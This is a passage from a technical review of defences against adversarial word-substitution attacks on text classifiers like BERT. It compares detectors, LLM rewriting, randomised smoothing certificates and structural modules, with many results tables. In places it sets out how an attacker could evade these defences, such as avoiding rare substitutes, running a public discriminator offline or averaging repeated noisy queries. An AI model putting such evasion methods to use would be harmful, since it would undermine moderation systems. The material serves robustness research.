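The detector needs attacked texts for training. Shen and colleagues used 2,000 per class, together with an equal number of unaltered texts. They left out the attack on which they were going to test the defence, but the remaining attacks also worked by substituting synonyms. The results for BERT under TextFooler were:

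| Dataset | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, TextShield | Accuracy on attacked texts, undefended | Accuracy on attacked texts, TextShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 92.3% | 88.3% | 28.0% | 86.5% |
| AG News | 94.6% | 94.0% | 45.5% | 89.5% |
| Yahoo Answers | 77.7% | 76.0% | 10.0% | 64.5% |

Accuracy on clean texts fell by four points for film reviews but by less than one for news. TextShield did less well against BERT-Attack, which chooses substitutes that fit the sentence. Accuracy on those texts rose from 6–11% to 63–65%, even though the detector's training data included examples of this attack.

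With batches of eight texts, BERT took 20 to 30 milliseconds and the full TextShield pipeline took 80 to 90. TextShield also needs the classifier's gradients, so it does not work with a model that returns only labels and probabilities.

### Rewriting every text

A rewriting defence does not have to identify which texts are adversarial. LLM-puri prompts a large language model to rewrite the text, and needs no examples of attacks or list of synonyms. MASKFil and MaskPure also rewrite texts, but they combine predictions on several random versions of each text.

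In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained a model specifically to rewrite adversarial inputs. To build it, which they called ATINTER, they ran TextFooler on the classifier's training set and trained T5, a language model that turns one text into another, to recover the original texts.

The training pairs include unfinished attacks. If TextFooler changes "dull" to "drab" in a review and then "wooden" to "stiff", the version with one change and the version with both become separate inputs, each with the original review as the correct output. Gupta and colleagues included the intermediate versions because every step of an attack lowers the probability of the correct label. They also paired unaltered texts with themselves so that the model would learn to leave ordinary texts alone.

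ATINTER lowered clean accuracy by no more than half a percentage point on any of four datasets. Gupta and colleagues measured robustness by the survival rate, which is one minus the attack success rate. For BERT under TextFooler, survival rose from 18.2% to 73.0% on AG News, but only from 4.8% to 24.0% on SST-2. Although ATINTER's training contained no misspellings, it raised survival under DeepWordBug on SST-2 from 18.6% to 25.3%. Against BAE, survival rose only from 33.9% to 34.2%.

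The same rewriter can also help with classifiers and datasets it was not trained for. The version trained for BERT on SST-2 raised RoBERTa's survival rate under TextFooler from 5.0% to 25.1% on the same dataset. On AG News, it raised BERT's from 18.2% to 30.8%, compared with 73.0% for a rewriter trained on news. Replacing the standard 220-million-parameter T5 with a 3-billion-parameter version raised the average survival rate over five attacks on SST-2 from 29.4% to 45.9%.

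Generating text slows prediction. The standard version took 95 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 22 for SHIELD, a defence that retrains part of the classifier.

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulation is All You Need*, used GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, to remove attacks without training it for the task. GPT-4o paraphrases each text, summarises it, and translates it into another language and back. The classifier labels all three versions, and the defence uses the majority label. If all three labels differ, the summary's label can break the tie, because summaries gave the best results.

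Sending texts to an outside company can be too expensive or raise privacy concerns, so Jiang and colleagues also trained three copies of GPT-2, a much smaller model, to imitate these rewrites, using GPT-4o's output on 10,000 sentences. The table gives BERT's accuracy on SST-2, rounded to whole percentages.

| Defence | No attack | DeepWordBug | PWWS | TextBugger | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
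| None | 92% | 16% | 12% | 27% | 5% |
| ATINTER | 91% | 26% | 25% | 42% | 24% |
| GPT-4o versions with voting | 92% | 90% | 82% | 89% | 79% |
| GPT-2 versions with voting | 89% | 86% | 77% | 80% | 74% |

Jiang and colleagues point out that rewriting with GPT-4o increased accuracy on unaltered texts from 91.70% to 92.06%, but their percentages fit a sample of 277 texts, where that difference is a single text. For RoBERTa on AG News, accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 94.58% to 92.42%, and to 88.81% with the GPT-2 rewriters. The method needs three generated texts and three classifications per input, and Jiang and colleagues do not report how much time or money this takes.

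The large gap between reformulation and ATINTER should be interpreted with some caution. Gupta and colleagues let each attack query the whole system, so every candidate text passed through the rewriter before the attacker saw a score. Jiang and colleagues attacked the bare classifier and then had GPT-4o rewrite the finished adversarial texts. This is an easier test for the defence, because the attack had searched for words that fooled BERT without checking whether their paraphrases would fool it too. The ATINTER figures in the table are within about two points of those Gupta and colleagues reported for the same attacks on SST-2. If the ATINTER figures in the table come from attacks that could query the rewriter, the two defences did not face the same test.

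### What an attacker can avoid

FGWS, RTD-Guard and TextShield were also tested on texts written to fool an undefended classifier. An attacker who knows about the defence could search for texts that fool the classifier without leaving the traces the defence detects. Chai and colleagues make this objection to passive methods in general, because such methods depend on particular patterns that attackers can stop producing.

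The obvious way to evade FGWS is to use only substitutes that are as common as the original words. In preliminary experiments by Mozes and colleagues, this restriction made the attacks much weaker because fewer candidates remained. FGWS may therefore be useful even against an attacker who evades it, since the restriction makes successful attacks harder to find. Mozes and colleagues left open how well FGWS would detect the attacks that still succeeded.

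An attacker could evade RTD-Guard in a similar way. ELECTRA's discriminator is public, so the attacker could run it locally and discard any substitute it marks as suspicious, without sending extra queries to the platform. RTD-Guard also relies on adversarial texts being easy to disrupt. Attacks such as TextFooler stop as soon as the label flips, often when the classifier gives the wrong label only a modest probability, such as 0.54 for the news item. If the attacker kept changing words after the label flipped, masking five of them might no longer move the probability by 0.3. Zhu and colleagues tested neither strategy.

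Rewriting leaves the attacker with less to avoid because the program changes ordinary words as well as suspicious ones. Gupta and colleagues argue that ATINTER is hard to attack because the attacker sees the classifier's probabilities but not the rewriter's. They did not test an attack designed for the rewriter, and they advise users to check whether it is vulnerable to one. In their ordinary tests, TextFooler queried the combined system and still made it misclassify 76% of the SST-2 texts it had initially classified correctly.

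Paraphrase attacks weaken detectors for a different reason. A fluent new sentence may contain no word that looks out of place. On AG News, TextShield's detector caught 96.6% of TextFooler's texts but only 80.5% and 76.8% of those from two sentence-level attacks. FGWS caught 67.0% and 60.3% of the texts from the same two sentence-level attacks. In principle, a rewriting defence could handle paraphrases better because it does not need to recognise them. The adversarial attacks in Gupta and colleagues' and Jiang and colleagues' experiments changed only words and characters, so the results do not show whether it does.

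### Labels that depend on style

Rewriting assumes that the correct label depends on what a text means. A paraphrased report of a football match, for example, is still sports news. But when the classifier has to determine who wrote a text, or in what period, much of the evidence is in the exact wording that the rewriter replaces.

Shill and Nandi tested this on detecting AI-written text. They reasoned that an attacker can tailor a document to a detector but cannot control how a paraphraser will rewrite it. They generated five paraphrases of each document and scored those instead of the original. They used Fast-DetectGPT, which estimates how much a text's likelihood under a language model would fall if a few words changed. High scores indicate machine writing.

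They measured the result by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written text scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. A detector that ranks every pair correctly has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

On 100 human and 100 machine documents, scoring the paraphrases lowered AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81. When the machine documents had already undergone a paraphrase attack, the defence lowered it from 0.96 to 0.77. The average score fell from 4.56 to −0.50 for machine texts and from −0.24 to −1.68 for human texts, which narrowed the gap between them from 4.80 to 1.18. The paraphraser had replaced much of each author's style with its own.

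Jiang and colleagues' paraphrasing would probably cause the same problem, since they prompt GPT-4o to remove distinctive writing styles and make the sentences neutral in tone. This is harmless when sorting news by subject, but in hate-speech detection, a more neutral version of a post might omit the insult that justified the label. Many advanced language models also restrict how they respond to harmful content, so Chai and colleagues chose the open model LLaMA to rewrite posts for their detector.

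## Random-noise defences: many altered copies and one combined prediction

A word-level attack searches for a combination of words that the classifier gets wrong. Changing a few more words at random often makes the attack fail. Random-noise defences therefore classify many randomly altered copies of each incoming text and combine the predictions.

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, measured how fragile adversarial texts are. They attacked a BERT classifier on SST-2, then ran a spelling checker on the adversarial texts and replaced a random quarter of the words with synonyms. This one round of changes, without multiple copies or voting, raised accuracy from 36.2% to 59.6% on TextFooler's texts and from 11.8% to 35.2% on BERT-Attack's. On unaltered texts, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.5%.

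When Wang and colleagues applied the random change to every text the attacks submitted during their search, accuracy reached 74.5% under TextFooler and 68.5% under BERT-Attack. They give two reasons why noise helps. An adversarial text usually lies just across the boundary between two classes, so a random change can push it back, whichever attack produced it. Noise also makes the classifier's scores unreliable, so an attacker who depends on them misjudges which words matter.

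Translating the text into another language and back did best on finished adversarial texts, with 76.6% accuracy for TextFooler's. It was almost useless during the attack, when accuracy was 36.0% under TextFooler and 8.5% under BERT-Attack, which is lower than with no defence. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the translation network, which an attack can fool like any other network. If the translator returned the same output each time, the attack would also have received consistent scores. This is another reason for caution about the GPT-4o rewriting defence, which Jiang and colleagues tested only on finished adversarial texts.

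### How the methods differ

Write x for the text, Z for a random copy of it and f for the classifier. The quantity that matters is the probability that a random copy gets the label c:

p_c(x) = P(f(Z) = c)

The defence returns the label with the largest p_c(x). The procedure is called randomised smoothing because p_c changes more gradually than f when a word changes. A text has too many possible altered copies to classify them all, so the defence estimates p_c from a sample. If 93 of 100 altered copies of a news item get the label "sports", the estimate for that label is 0.93.

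| Defence | Random change | Does the classifier train on noisy text? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | Replaces words with related words | Yes |
| RanMASK | Hides words behind a placeholder | Yes |
| MASKFil | Hides words, then fills the gaps with a language model | Yes, while also learning to fill gaps |
| MaskPure | Hides words, then fills the gaps with a language model | No |
| Sample Shielding | Keeps a random 30% of the words or sentences | No |
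| AdvFooler | Adds noise to values inside the network | No |
| AdaptDel | Deletes words | Yes |

Training on noisy text matters most when the altered copies look very unlike ordinary writing. RanMASK may hide 90% of the words, leaving four words of a 40-word news item. A classifier trained only on complete sentences is likely to do badly on such fragments, so RanMASK needs a newly trained classifier for each dataset and masking rate. *SAFER* replaces words at random in every training batch. With BERT, this training adjusts only the top layer.

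MASKFil trains one network both to fill in hidden words and to classify text. Gietz and Kalita suspected that the two tasks interfere with each other, so MaskPure uses two networks. One is an ordinary BERT classifier, and the other is a copy of BERT tuned to fill in hidden words in the same kind of text, so that its output resembles the classifier's training data. MaskPure makes 11 copies of each text and hides 30% of the words in each.

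Sample Shielding, introduced in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (Rusert and Srinivasan, 2022), relies on attacks changing few words. It makes 100 fragments of a text, each with a random 30% of its words, and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. If an attacker has altered two words of a long text, about 49% of the fragments contain neither of them and only 9% contain both. Sampling whole sentences works better for BERT on long reviews, but an AG News item has too few sentences to sample from. On AG News texts altered by TextFooler, sentence sampling raised BERT's accuracy only from 18.7% to 29.6%, while word sampling raised it to 75.5%.

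### SAFER's certificate

Random copies also make it possible to prove that some attacks must fail. For each word w, SAFER's proof uses the attacker's synonym set, S(w), and a second list, P(w), from which the defence picks replacements with equal probability when it makes copies. P(w) is usually larger because it includes synonyms of synonyms, up to a limit of K words.

Suppose the attacker replaces w with w′. The defence now draws from P(w′) instead of P(w). If the two lists have the same size and share 95% of their members, then 95% of the draws are equally likely either way. SAFER takes the worst case over all permitted substitutions:

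q(w) = the smallest value of |P(w) ∩ P(w′)| / |P(w)| for any w′ in S(w)

The draws for different words are independent, so the shared part of the whole sentence is at least the product of these overlaps. Only the rest can differ:

Q = 1 − q(w₁) × q(w₂) × … × q(w_R)

Here R is the number of words the attacker may change, and the product uses the R words with the smallest overlaps. No substitution can move any label's probability by more than Q. In the worst case, the correct label y loses Q and its closest rival b gains Q, so SAFER certifies the text if

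p_y(x) − p_b(x) > 2Q

For example, if an attacker can change two words with overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90, then Q is 1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 0.145, and the lead must exceed 0.29. A split of 93% to 7% among the copies is enough, but 60% to 40% is not. Because p_y and p_b are estimated from a sample, the defence must also allow for sampling error, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%.

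In SAFER's experiments, the attacker could change every word. The product would then shrink towards zero unless most of the overlaps were exactly 1. An overlap of 1 occurs when a whole cluster of linked synonyms fits within the limit K, because all its members then have the same replacement list. A larger K therefore makes more substitutions harmless, but it also allows replacements that are further from the original meaning. With a small convolutional network on IMDB, the results were:

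| Limit K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the defence both labels correctly and certifies. With BERT, SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. In the same setting, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of an undefended BERT from 91% to 20.1%.

This guarantee holds only if the attacker chooses from the defender's synonym sets. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, where the attacker and defender used different synonym lists, SAFER's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler was 39.5%, less than half the certified figure. The different lists may not explain the whole gap, because the benchmark also averaged scores from only 16 copies.

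### RanMASK's certificate

RanMASK needs no synonym list. Its certificate covers replacing any d words with any others, as long as the text keeps its length. Gietz and Kalita restate the theorem to extend it to MaskPure.

Let a text have j words, of which each random copy keeps k and hides the rest. Take the original text x and an attacked version x′ that differs from it in d positions. If a copy hides all d positions, the copies of x and x′ are identical and get the same label. The labels can differ only for copies that keep at least one changed word, and the share of such copies is

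Δ = 1 − C(j − d, k) / C(j, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Among these copies of the original text, let β be the share with the correct label c. At worst, the attack turns all of those wrong, so

p_c(x) − p_c(x′) ≤ βΔ

If p_c(x) − βΔ is more than one half, most copies of the attacked text still get the correct label, so the combined prediction is also correct.

If each copy of a 40-word news item keeps 4 words and the attacker changes 2, a copy hides both changed words with probability C(38, 4) / C(40, 4) = 73,815 / 91,390 ≈ 0.81, so Δ ≈ 0.19. The value of β depends on which words the attacker changes, but it cannot exceed 1. With β = 1, a certificate requires p_c(x) to be above about 0.50 + 0.19 = 0.69. If 80% of the copies of the original item get the label "sports", replacing any two words cannot change the combined prediction, sampling error aside.

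| Words changed | Copies that keep a changed word | Required p_c(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 28% | 0.78 |
| 5 | 43% | 0.93 |
| 7 | 55% | No certificate possible |

RanMASK has to hide most of the words to certify a prediction. If each copy kept half of the words, one changed word would appear in half of the copies, and even a unanimous vote would give no certificate. But heavy masking makes classification harder. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, clean accuracy on AG News was 91.7% with 90% of the words hidden, compared with 94.5% for an undefended BERT.

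MaskPure can use the same theorem if its language model always fills the same gaps in the same way. Gietz and Kalita report that MaskPure certified a median of one changed word on AG News with only 30% of the words hidden. This result is inconsistent with their own criterion, because a changed word would appear in 70% of the copies, leaving only 30% that an attack cannot affect. Their figure for RanMASK, a median of five changed words with 90% hidden, is consistent with the criterion.

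### Certificates for inserted and deleted words

Adding or removing a word shifts every later word to a new position, so RanMASK's position-by-position comparison no longer applies. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies texts against a limited number of edits, each of which inserts, deletes or substitutes one word.

Huang and colleagues' defence makes copies by deleting words at random. Deletion is useful because it can turn texts of different lengths into the same fragment. "The plot is dull" and "The plot is really dull" can both become "plot dull". The more words two texts share in the same order, the more their random fragments overlap, and the less p_c can differ between them. They use this overlap to calculate the worst case for every possible mix of r edits, and increase r until the combined prediction might no longer be the correct label.

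Earlier methods of this type deleted the same share of words from every text. Huang and colleagues delete more from long texts, because these usually repeat the evidence for their label. In their main setting, the deletion rate for a text of n words is the larger of 90% and

1 − k/n

where k is one tenth of the average text length, or 23 words for IMDB. The formula gives 90% for a 230-word review and 95% for a 460-word one, so each copy keeps about 23 words in both cases. A variant called AdaptDel+ tunes the rate separately for different ranges of length.

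The next table compares both methods with CERT-ED, which uses a fixed rate of 90%. The certified edits are averages over all test texts, and misclassified texts count as zero. All three methods use RoBERTa, which correctly labels 93.5% of the IMDB reviews and 98.0% of the emails without a defence.

| Method | IMDB: clean accuracy | IMDB: certified edits | Spam emails: clean accuracy | Spam emails: certified edits |
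|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-ED | 88.3% | 2.4 | 97.8% | 5.0 |
| AdaptDel | 88.0% | 2.9 | 97.7% | 6.3 |
| AdaptDel+ | 88.1% | 2.8 | 96.9% | 12.4 |

Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each additional edit multiplies this number by the number of words and positions an attacker could choose, so a few more edits can increase it enormously. For film reviews, the guarantee still covers fewer than three edits in a text of about 230 words. In Jin and colleagues' tests on IMDB, TextFooler changed about 6% of the words, or roughly a dozen in a review of that length.

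### Why paraphrases fall outside the guarantees

None of these certificates covers free paraphrase. SAFER's covers only listed synonyms in the same positions, and RanMASK's only texts of the same length. AdaptDel's allows the length to change, but a paraphrase quickly exceeds the permitted number of edits. For example, TREPAT rewrites "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease", which takes five substitutions and one deletion in an 11-word sentence. A paraphrase attack may rewrite many sentences.

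The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Inserting "not" into "The plot is dull" takes one edit and reverses the opinion. A certificate for one edit guarantees that the classifier's label stays the same, even if the correct label has changed. RanMASK's certificate has the same flaw, since it treats replacing "dull" with "brilliant" like any other single change. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

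A certificate for paraphrases would have to cover all texts with the same meaning, and no synonym table or edit limit describes that set. Random copies may still help against paraphrases in practice. In Wang and colleagues' tests on SST-2, substituting random synonyms during the SCPN attack, which generates paraphrases, raised accuracy from 71.8% to 80.8%. However, SCPN was already a weak attack, and its texts needed a similarity of only 0.4 to the originals.

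### Averaging scores or counting votes

The defence can combine the predictions for its copies in two main ways. It can average their logits, or it can count each copy's predicted label as one vote and report the share of votes as a probability. Li and colleagues tested both on AG News under the TextFooler attack, where an undefended BERT had an accuracy of 19.1%.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under attack, averaged logits | Under attack, majority vote |
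|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% hidden | 94.5% | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% hidden | 91.7% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Voting more than doubled SAFER's accuracy under attack without changing its clean accuracy. According to Li and colleagues, this is because voting hinders attacks that rely on scores. TextFooler looks for drops in the probability of the correct label, such as the fall from 0.97 to 0.64 when "drab" replaced "dull" in the film-review example. If every random copy reacts in the same way, averaging gives a probability of 0.64, and the attack continues from there. With voting, every copy still predicts the correct label, so the reported probability stays at 1 and provides no basis for choosing "drab". If no candidate lowers the score, the attack leaves the word unchanged.

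The two RanMASK rows support this explanation. Hiding 5% of the words added only 2.4 points to BERT's accuracy under attack with averaged logits, but 49.5 points with voting. Hiding so few words barely alters the text, so the copies nearly always agree and the vote gives the attacker almost no information. When RanMASK hides 90% of the words, the copies disagree more often and the attacker can learn from the varying vote shares. Voting added only 10 points in that case.

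Gietz and Kalita isolate the effect even better in their experiments with MaskPure. They compared averaged scores and vote shares with a third output, which assigns a probability of 1 to the winning label and 0 to the others. In their example, the classifier gives one class scores of 0.90, 0.76, 1.00, 0.81 and 0.16 across five copies of a text.

| What the attacker receives | Score for that class | Accuracy on AG News under TextFooler |
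|---|---|---|
| Average of the scores | 0.73 | 53.5% |
| Share of the votes | 0.80 | 69.3% |
| Winning label only | 1.00 | 84.0% |

For any given set of copies, the classification is the same whether the attacker sees the share of the votes or only the winning label. Apart from chance, the 14.7-point difference between those two rows must therefore come from what the attacker can see, not from the classifier being better at recognising the altered texts.

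This also changes the comparison between MaskPure and MASKFil, which averages its scores. When TextFooler had 12 candidates per word on AG News, MaskPure's best accuracy was 85.8%, but with averaged scores it reached 63.9%, compared with 61.5% reported for MASKFil. On IMDB, MaskPure reached 73.0% with averaged scores and MASKFil 81.5%, although Gietz and Kalita tested MaskPure on only 100 reviews. With 50 candidates on AG News, MaskPure was still well ahead, at 53.5% to 34.9%.

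Hiding scores makes an attack harder, and a platform may reasonably want to do it. But a platform that shows users only whether a post was published already hides its scores without needing random copies. An attacker with a copy of the underlying classifier can read the scores directly. Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaged logits for judging whether a defence works, even though they expect voting to help in practice.

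### One lucky draw

Random defences raise another measurement problem because the same text can get a different label each time it is classified. An attack that submits hundreds of versions may find one that the classifier mislabels only because of an unlucky set of copies. Rusert and Srinivasan examined this by varying what the attacker knew and when the result was scored. The table gives BERT's accuracy against TextFooler with word sampling as the defence.

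| Attack and scoring | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker fools an unprotected copy of the classifier, then submits the text once | 74.4% | 75.5% |
| The attacker fools a protected copy, then submits the text once | 80% | 81% |
| The attacker fools the protected classifier, and its first error counts | 18% | 48% |

Sample Shielding used 100 fragments per text in the unprotected-copy test. The other tests used 30 and covered only 100 texts per dataset. Knowing about the defence did not help an attacker whose text was tested on a new random draw. Rusert and Srinivasan conclude that the random scores had misled the attacker. When they counted an attack as successful at the first error, without a new draw, the same defence looked far weaker.

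The relevant figure depends on how the attacker works. Someone who prepares a text on a private copy of the classifier and posts it once faces a new random draw. Someone who tests versions on the platform itself succeeds at the classifier's first error, although Rusert and Srinivasan argue that a website would notice hundreds of nearly identical submissions. They did not test an attacker who works offline and checks each finished text against several new draws before posting it, which would remove texts that had fooled the classifier only by chance.

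### Noise inside the network

Classifying many copies is slow. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) timed several defences on the IMDB test set in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*. BERT alone took 75 seconds, RanMASK 1,752 and SAFER 1,772. Their own AdvFooler took 77 seconds because it classifies each text only once.

AdvFooler leaves the words alone and adds a small random vector to the internal values that enter each layer of the network:

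z_next = h(z + ε)

Here z is the input to a layer, h is the calculation the layer performs, and ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Unlike the usual defence in this family, AdvFooler makes no copies and takes no vote. It aims to disrupt the attack's ranking of words. TextFooler ranks each word by the difference between two scores, and AdvFooler adds random noise to both. In one AG News item, the noise made "Yesterday" appear more important than "Airlines", originally the most important word.

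The defender can adjust the amount of noise without retraining. Hoang and colleagues aimed to lose no more than about one percentage point of clean accuracy, but they lost slightly more on AG News.

| Defence for BERT | AG News: clean | AG News: under TextFooler | IMDB: clean | IMDB: under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 36.8% | 92.1% | 11.9% |
| SAFER | 94.4% | 46.7% | 92.1% | 50.5% |
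| RanMASK | 90.1% | 54.6% | 92.6% | 35.8% |
| AdvFooler | 93.7% | 50.1% | 91.9% | 49.1% |

AdvFooler came close to the best of the slower random defences on both datasets. On AG News, it also raised the average number of queries from 317 to 701. Developers can add it to a network that already has another defence. Adding it to a network trained with FreeLB, a form of adversarial training, raised accuracy on AG News under TextFooler from 49.9% to 63.2%.

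An attacker can counter this defence by submitting each version several times and averaging the scores. The noise has a mean of zero, so the average importance of a word approaches its original value. Averaging n submissions divides the variance by n but requires n times as many queries. Hoang and colleagues described this attack but did not test it. They did test an attack that uses only labels, and gave each resulting text to the classifier five more times to exclude attacks that had succeeded by chance. Accuracy was 58.3% without the defence and between 78.8% and 85.7% with it, depending on the amount of noise.

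Wang and colleagues tested a similar adaptive attack against random synonym substitution. At each step, it made five random variants of the current text, submitted them and used the average score. This lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 72.3% to 65.8% on SST-2 and from 89.2% to 87.3% on IMDB. Across four datasets and two attacks, the drop was between 2 and 7 points. They suggest that averaging helps attackers less with text than with images because text attacks do not follow gradients, and because few altered sentences fool the classifier under most random changes.

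That is encouraging for random defences, but the test was mild. Five variants give only a rough average, and the starting accuracies match those of Wang and colleagues' full system, in which a separate detector decides which texts to randomise. The small drops may therefore be partly due to the detector as well as the noise.

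## Defences that change the network's structure

Structure-based defences add or replace parts of the network, unlike AdvFooler, which disturbs the values inside a network without altering its design. Chai and colleagues excluded structure-based defences from their tests because these defences alter the detector's design. Some alter it much less than others. The textual manifold defence, DiffuseDef and PURE each insert one module near the end of an existing language model, while interval bound propagation and S-GBT work only with certain kinds of network.

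### The textual manifold defence

BERT turns a text into a vector, and a small final classifier turns that vector into a label. In *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Nguyen and Luu (2022) borrow from image research the idea that the vectors of ordinary inputs occupy only a small part of the available space, called the manifold, and that adversarial inputs tend to fall outside it. Their defence moves each vector back to the manifold before classifying it.

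To learn where the manifold lies, they train a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the vectors of clean texts. Its generator turns random numbers into artificial text vectors, and its discriminator is trained to distinguish these from real ones. During training, the generator's output grows closer to the real vectors.

Text vectors form separate clusters, which an ordinary GAN cannot reproduce. Its generator is a continuous function on a connected space, so its outputs form one connected region that includes points in the gaps between clusters. Nguyen and Luu therefore use InfoGAN, which has an extra input that selects a cluster. When they replaced it with an ordinary GAN, BERT's accuracy on IMDB under BERT-Attack fell from 33.7% to 4.3%.

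For a new text with vector t, a further network estimates the cluster, c_t. The defence then tries k random inputs z and keeps the one, z*, whose output is closest to t:

t̂ = G(z*, c_t), where z* minimises ‖G(z, c_t) − t‖

G is the generator, and the classifier labels t̂ instead of t.

Nguyen and Luu also used the distance between t and t̂ to test the idea behind the defence. Texts produced by BERT-Attack were clearly further from the manifold than clean IMDB reviews. Reviews with the same share of words replaced by random synonyms were not, so word substitution alone does not explain the distance.

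The table shows BERT's accuracy with and without the defence.

| Dataset | Clean, undefended | Clean, manifold defence | TextFooler, undefended | TextFooler, SAFER | TextFooler, manifold defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.4% | 94.3% | 27.9% | 35.5% | 50.0% |
| IMDB | 92.2% | 92.2% | 2.3% | 39.1% | 44.2% |
| Yelp | 95.3% | 95.2% | 10.5% | 25.8% | 40.9% |

Trying more values of z brought t̂ closer to t but slightly reduced robustness. Nguyen and Luu suspect that large samples include unlikely values of z, whose outputs lie off the true manifold. Another possible explanation is that a very close copy of an adversarial vector misleads the classifier just as the original does. The random draws may also improve robustness by making the scores less reliable for the attacker, but the experiments do not separate this effect from that of the projection.

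### DiffuseDef: adding noise and removing it

DiffuseDef is designed to clean a text's internal representation rather than replace it with an artificial one. It uses diffusion, a technique from image generation in which a network learns to predict the noise in a noisy input.

Li, Zhou and colleagues start with an adversarially trained BERT and freeze it. They insert one extra layer before the classifier and train it on clean texts. If h is the hidden state (the vectors that BERT produces for a text), the noisy version at step t is

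h_t = √ā_t · h + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

where ε is random noise and ā_t shrinks as t grows, so later steps are noisier. The layer receives h_t and t and learns to predict ε.

To classify a new text, DiffuseDef goes through four steps:

1. BERT computes the hidden state once.
2. DiffuseDef makes ten copies and adds a little random noise to each. With the published settings, a copy is 0.99995h + 0.01ε.
3. The extra layer predicts the noise in each copy and subtracts part of it, five times in a row.
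4. The classifier labels the average of the ten results.

Li, Zhou and colleagues removed adversarial training, denoising and averaging in turn and measured accuracy on AG News under TextFooler.

| Version | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 10.2% |
| Adversarial training only (FreeLB++) | 54.7% |
| DiffuseDef without denoising | 57.1% |
| DiffuseDef without averaging | 64.2% |
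| DiffuseDef without adversarial training | 80.3% |
| Full DiffuseDef | 84.5% |

Denoising and averaging together add 30 points to FreeLB++, and clean accuracy falls only from 95.0% to 94.8%. Averaging without denoising adds little, probably because the initial noise is so small that the copies barely differ. Adversarial training adds only about four points when denoising and averaging are already in use.

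Some of this gain may come from confusing the attacker. TextFooler needed 877 queries per text against DiffuseDef, compared with 426 against FreeLB++, and Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute such increases to randomness in the hidden state. DiffuseDef also helped against two white-box attacks, though less reliably. It raised accuracy from 19.6% to 59.4% under T-PGD on AG News, but only from 3.4% to 28.2% under SemAttack on IMDB. Neither attack was designed specifically to defeat DiffuseDef.

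DiffuseDef needs less computation than classifying ten whole texts because the copies pass only through the extra layer. For an input of 256 tokens (words or word fragments), BERT alone needs 46 billion operations, DiffuseDef 267 billion, and SAFER with ten copies 459 billion.

### PURE: subtracting the shared direction

Wang, Xiao and colleagues based PURE on the observation that the token vectors of a sentence often share a dominant direction, which very common words tend to follow. They suspect that attacks exploit this direction and that spreading the vectors more evenly makes the classifier's decisions more stable.

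Let X be a table with one row for each token's vector in the last layer. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds v₁, the direction of length 1 that accounts for the largest share of the squared values in X. PURE then subtracts each row's component along it:

X ← X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ

Take a sentence of two tokens with vectors (4, 0) and (3, 5). Their strongest direction is v₁ = (1, 1)/√2.

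| Token | Original vector | Part along v₁ | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, −2) |
| Second | (3, 5) | (4, 4) | (−1, 1) |

The squares of the original entries add up to 50, and those of the remaining entries to 10, so this step removed 80% of the total. If an attack had moved the vectors mainly along v₁, the step would remove most of its effect. It would also remove any useful information in that direction, which is why PURE usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

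The module then uses a form of attention with no trainable parameters to update each remaining vector based on the others, and averages the results into a sentence vector. Developers fine-tune the whole network with the module in place. On SST-2, BERT's clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.9%, while accuracy under TextFooler rose from 6.3% to 30.4%. Across six datasets and three attacks, PURE had the highest accuracy under attack in 15 of 18 comparisons with nine other defences. On one graphics card, it increased training time by about 20% and prediction time by about 10%.

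The ablation results complicate the geometric explanation.

| Version on SST-2 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 92.1% | 6.3% |
| Direction removal only | 91.7% | 10.3% |
| Parameter-free attention only | 92.0% | 16.1% |
| Both | 90.9% | 30.4% |

Removing the direction does less on its own than the attention step. The full version also computes v₁ with a fast randomised method. With an exact calculation, accuracy under TextFooler was 24.5% on SST-2. On MRPC, a paraphrase-recognition dataset, it was 3.9% with the exact method and 17.2% with the randomised one, compared with 2.3% for undefended BERT, so nearly all the benefit on that dataset depended on randomness. Wang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that the randomness makes attacks harder to construct and acts as regularisation. The exact method also had lower clean accuracy on MRPC, 75.8% against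 82.2%, so the difference in robustness probably arises partly in training.

PURE's effect also varies with the language model. For Qwen2.5, which generates text from left to right, removing one direction raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 5.7% to 9.1%. Removing three raised it to 13.2%. Removing five added little more and cut clean accuracy from 93.5% to 87.6%.

### Interval bound propagation

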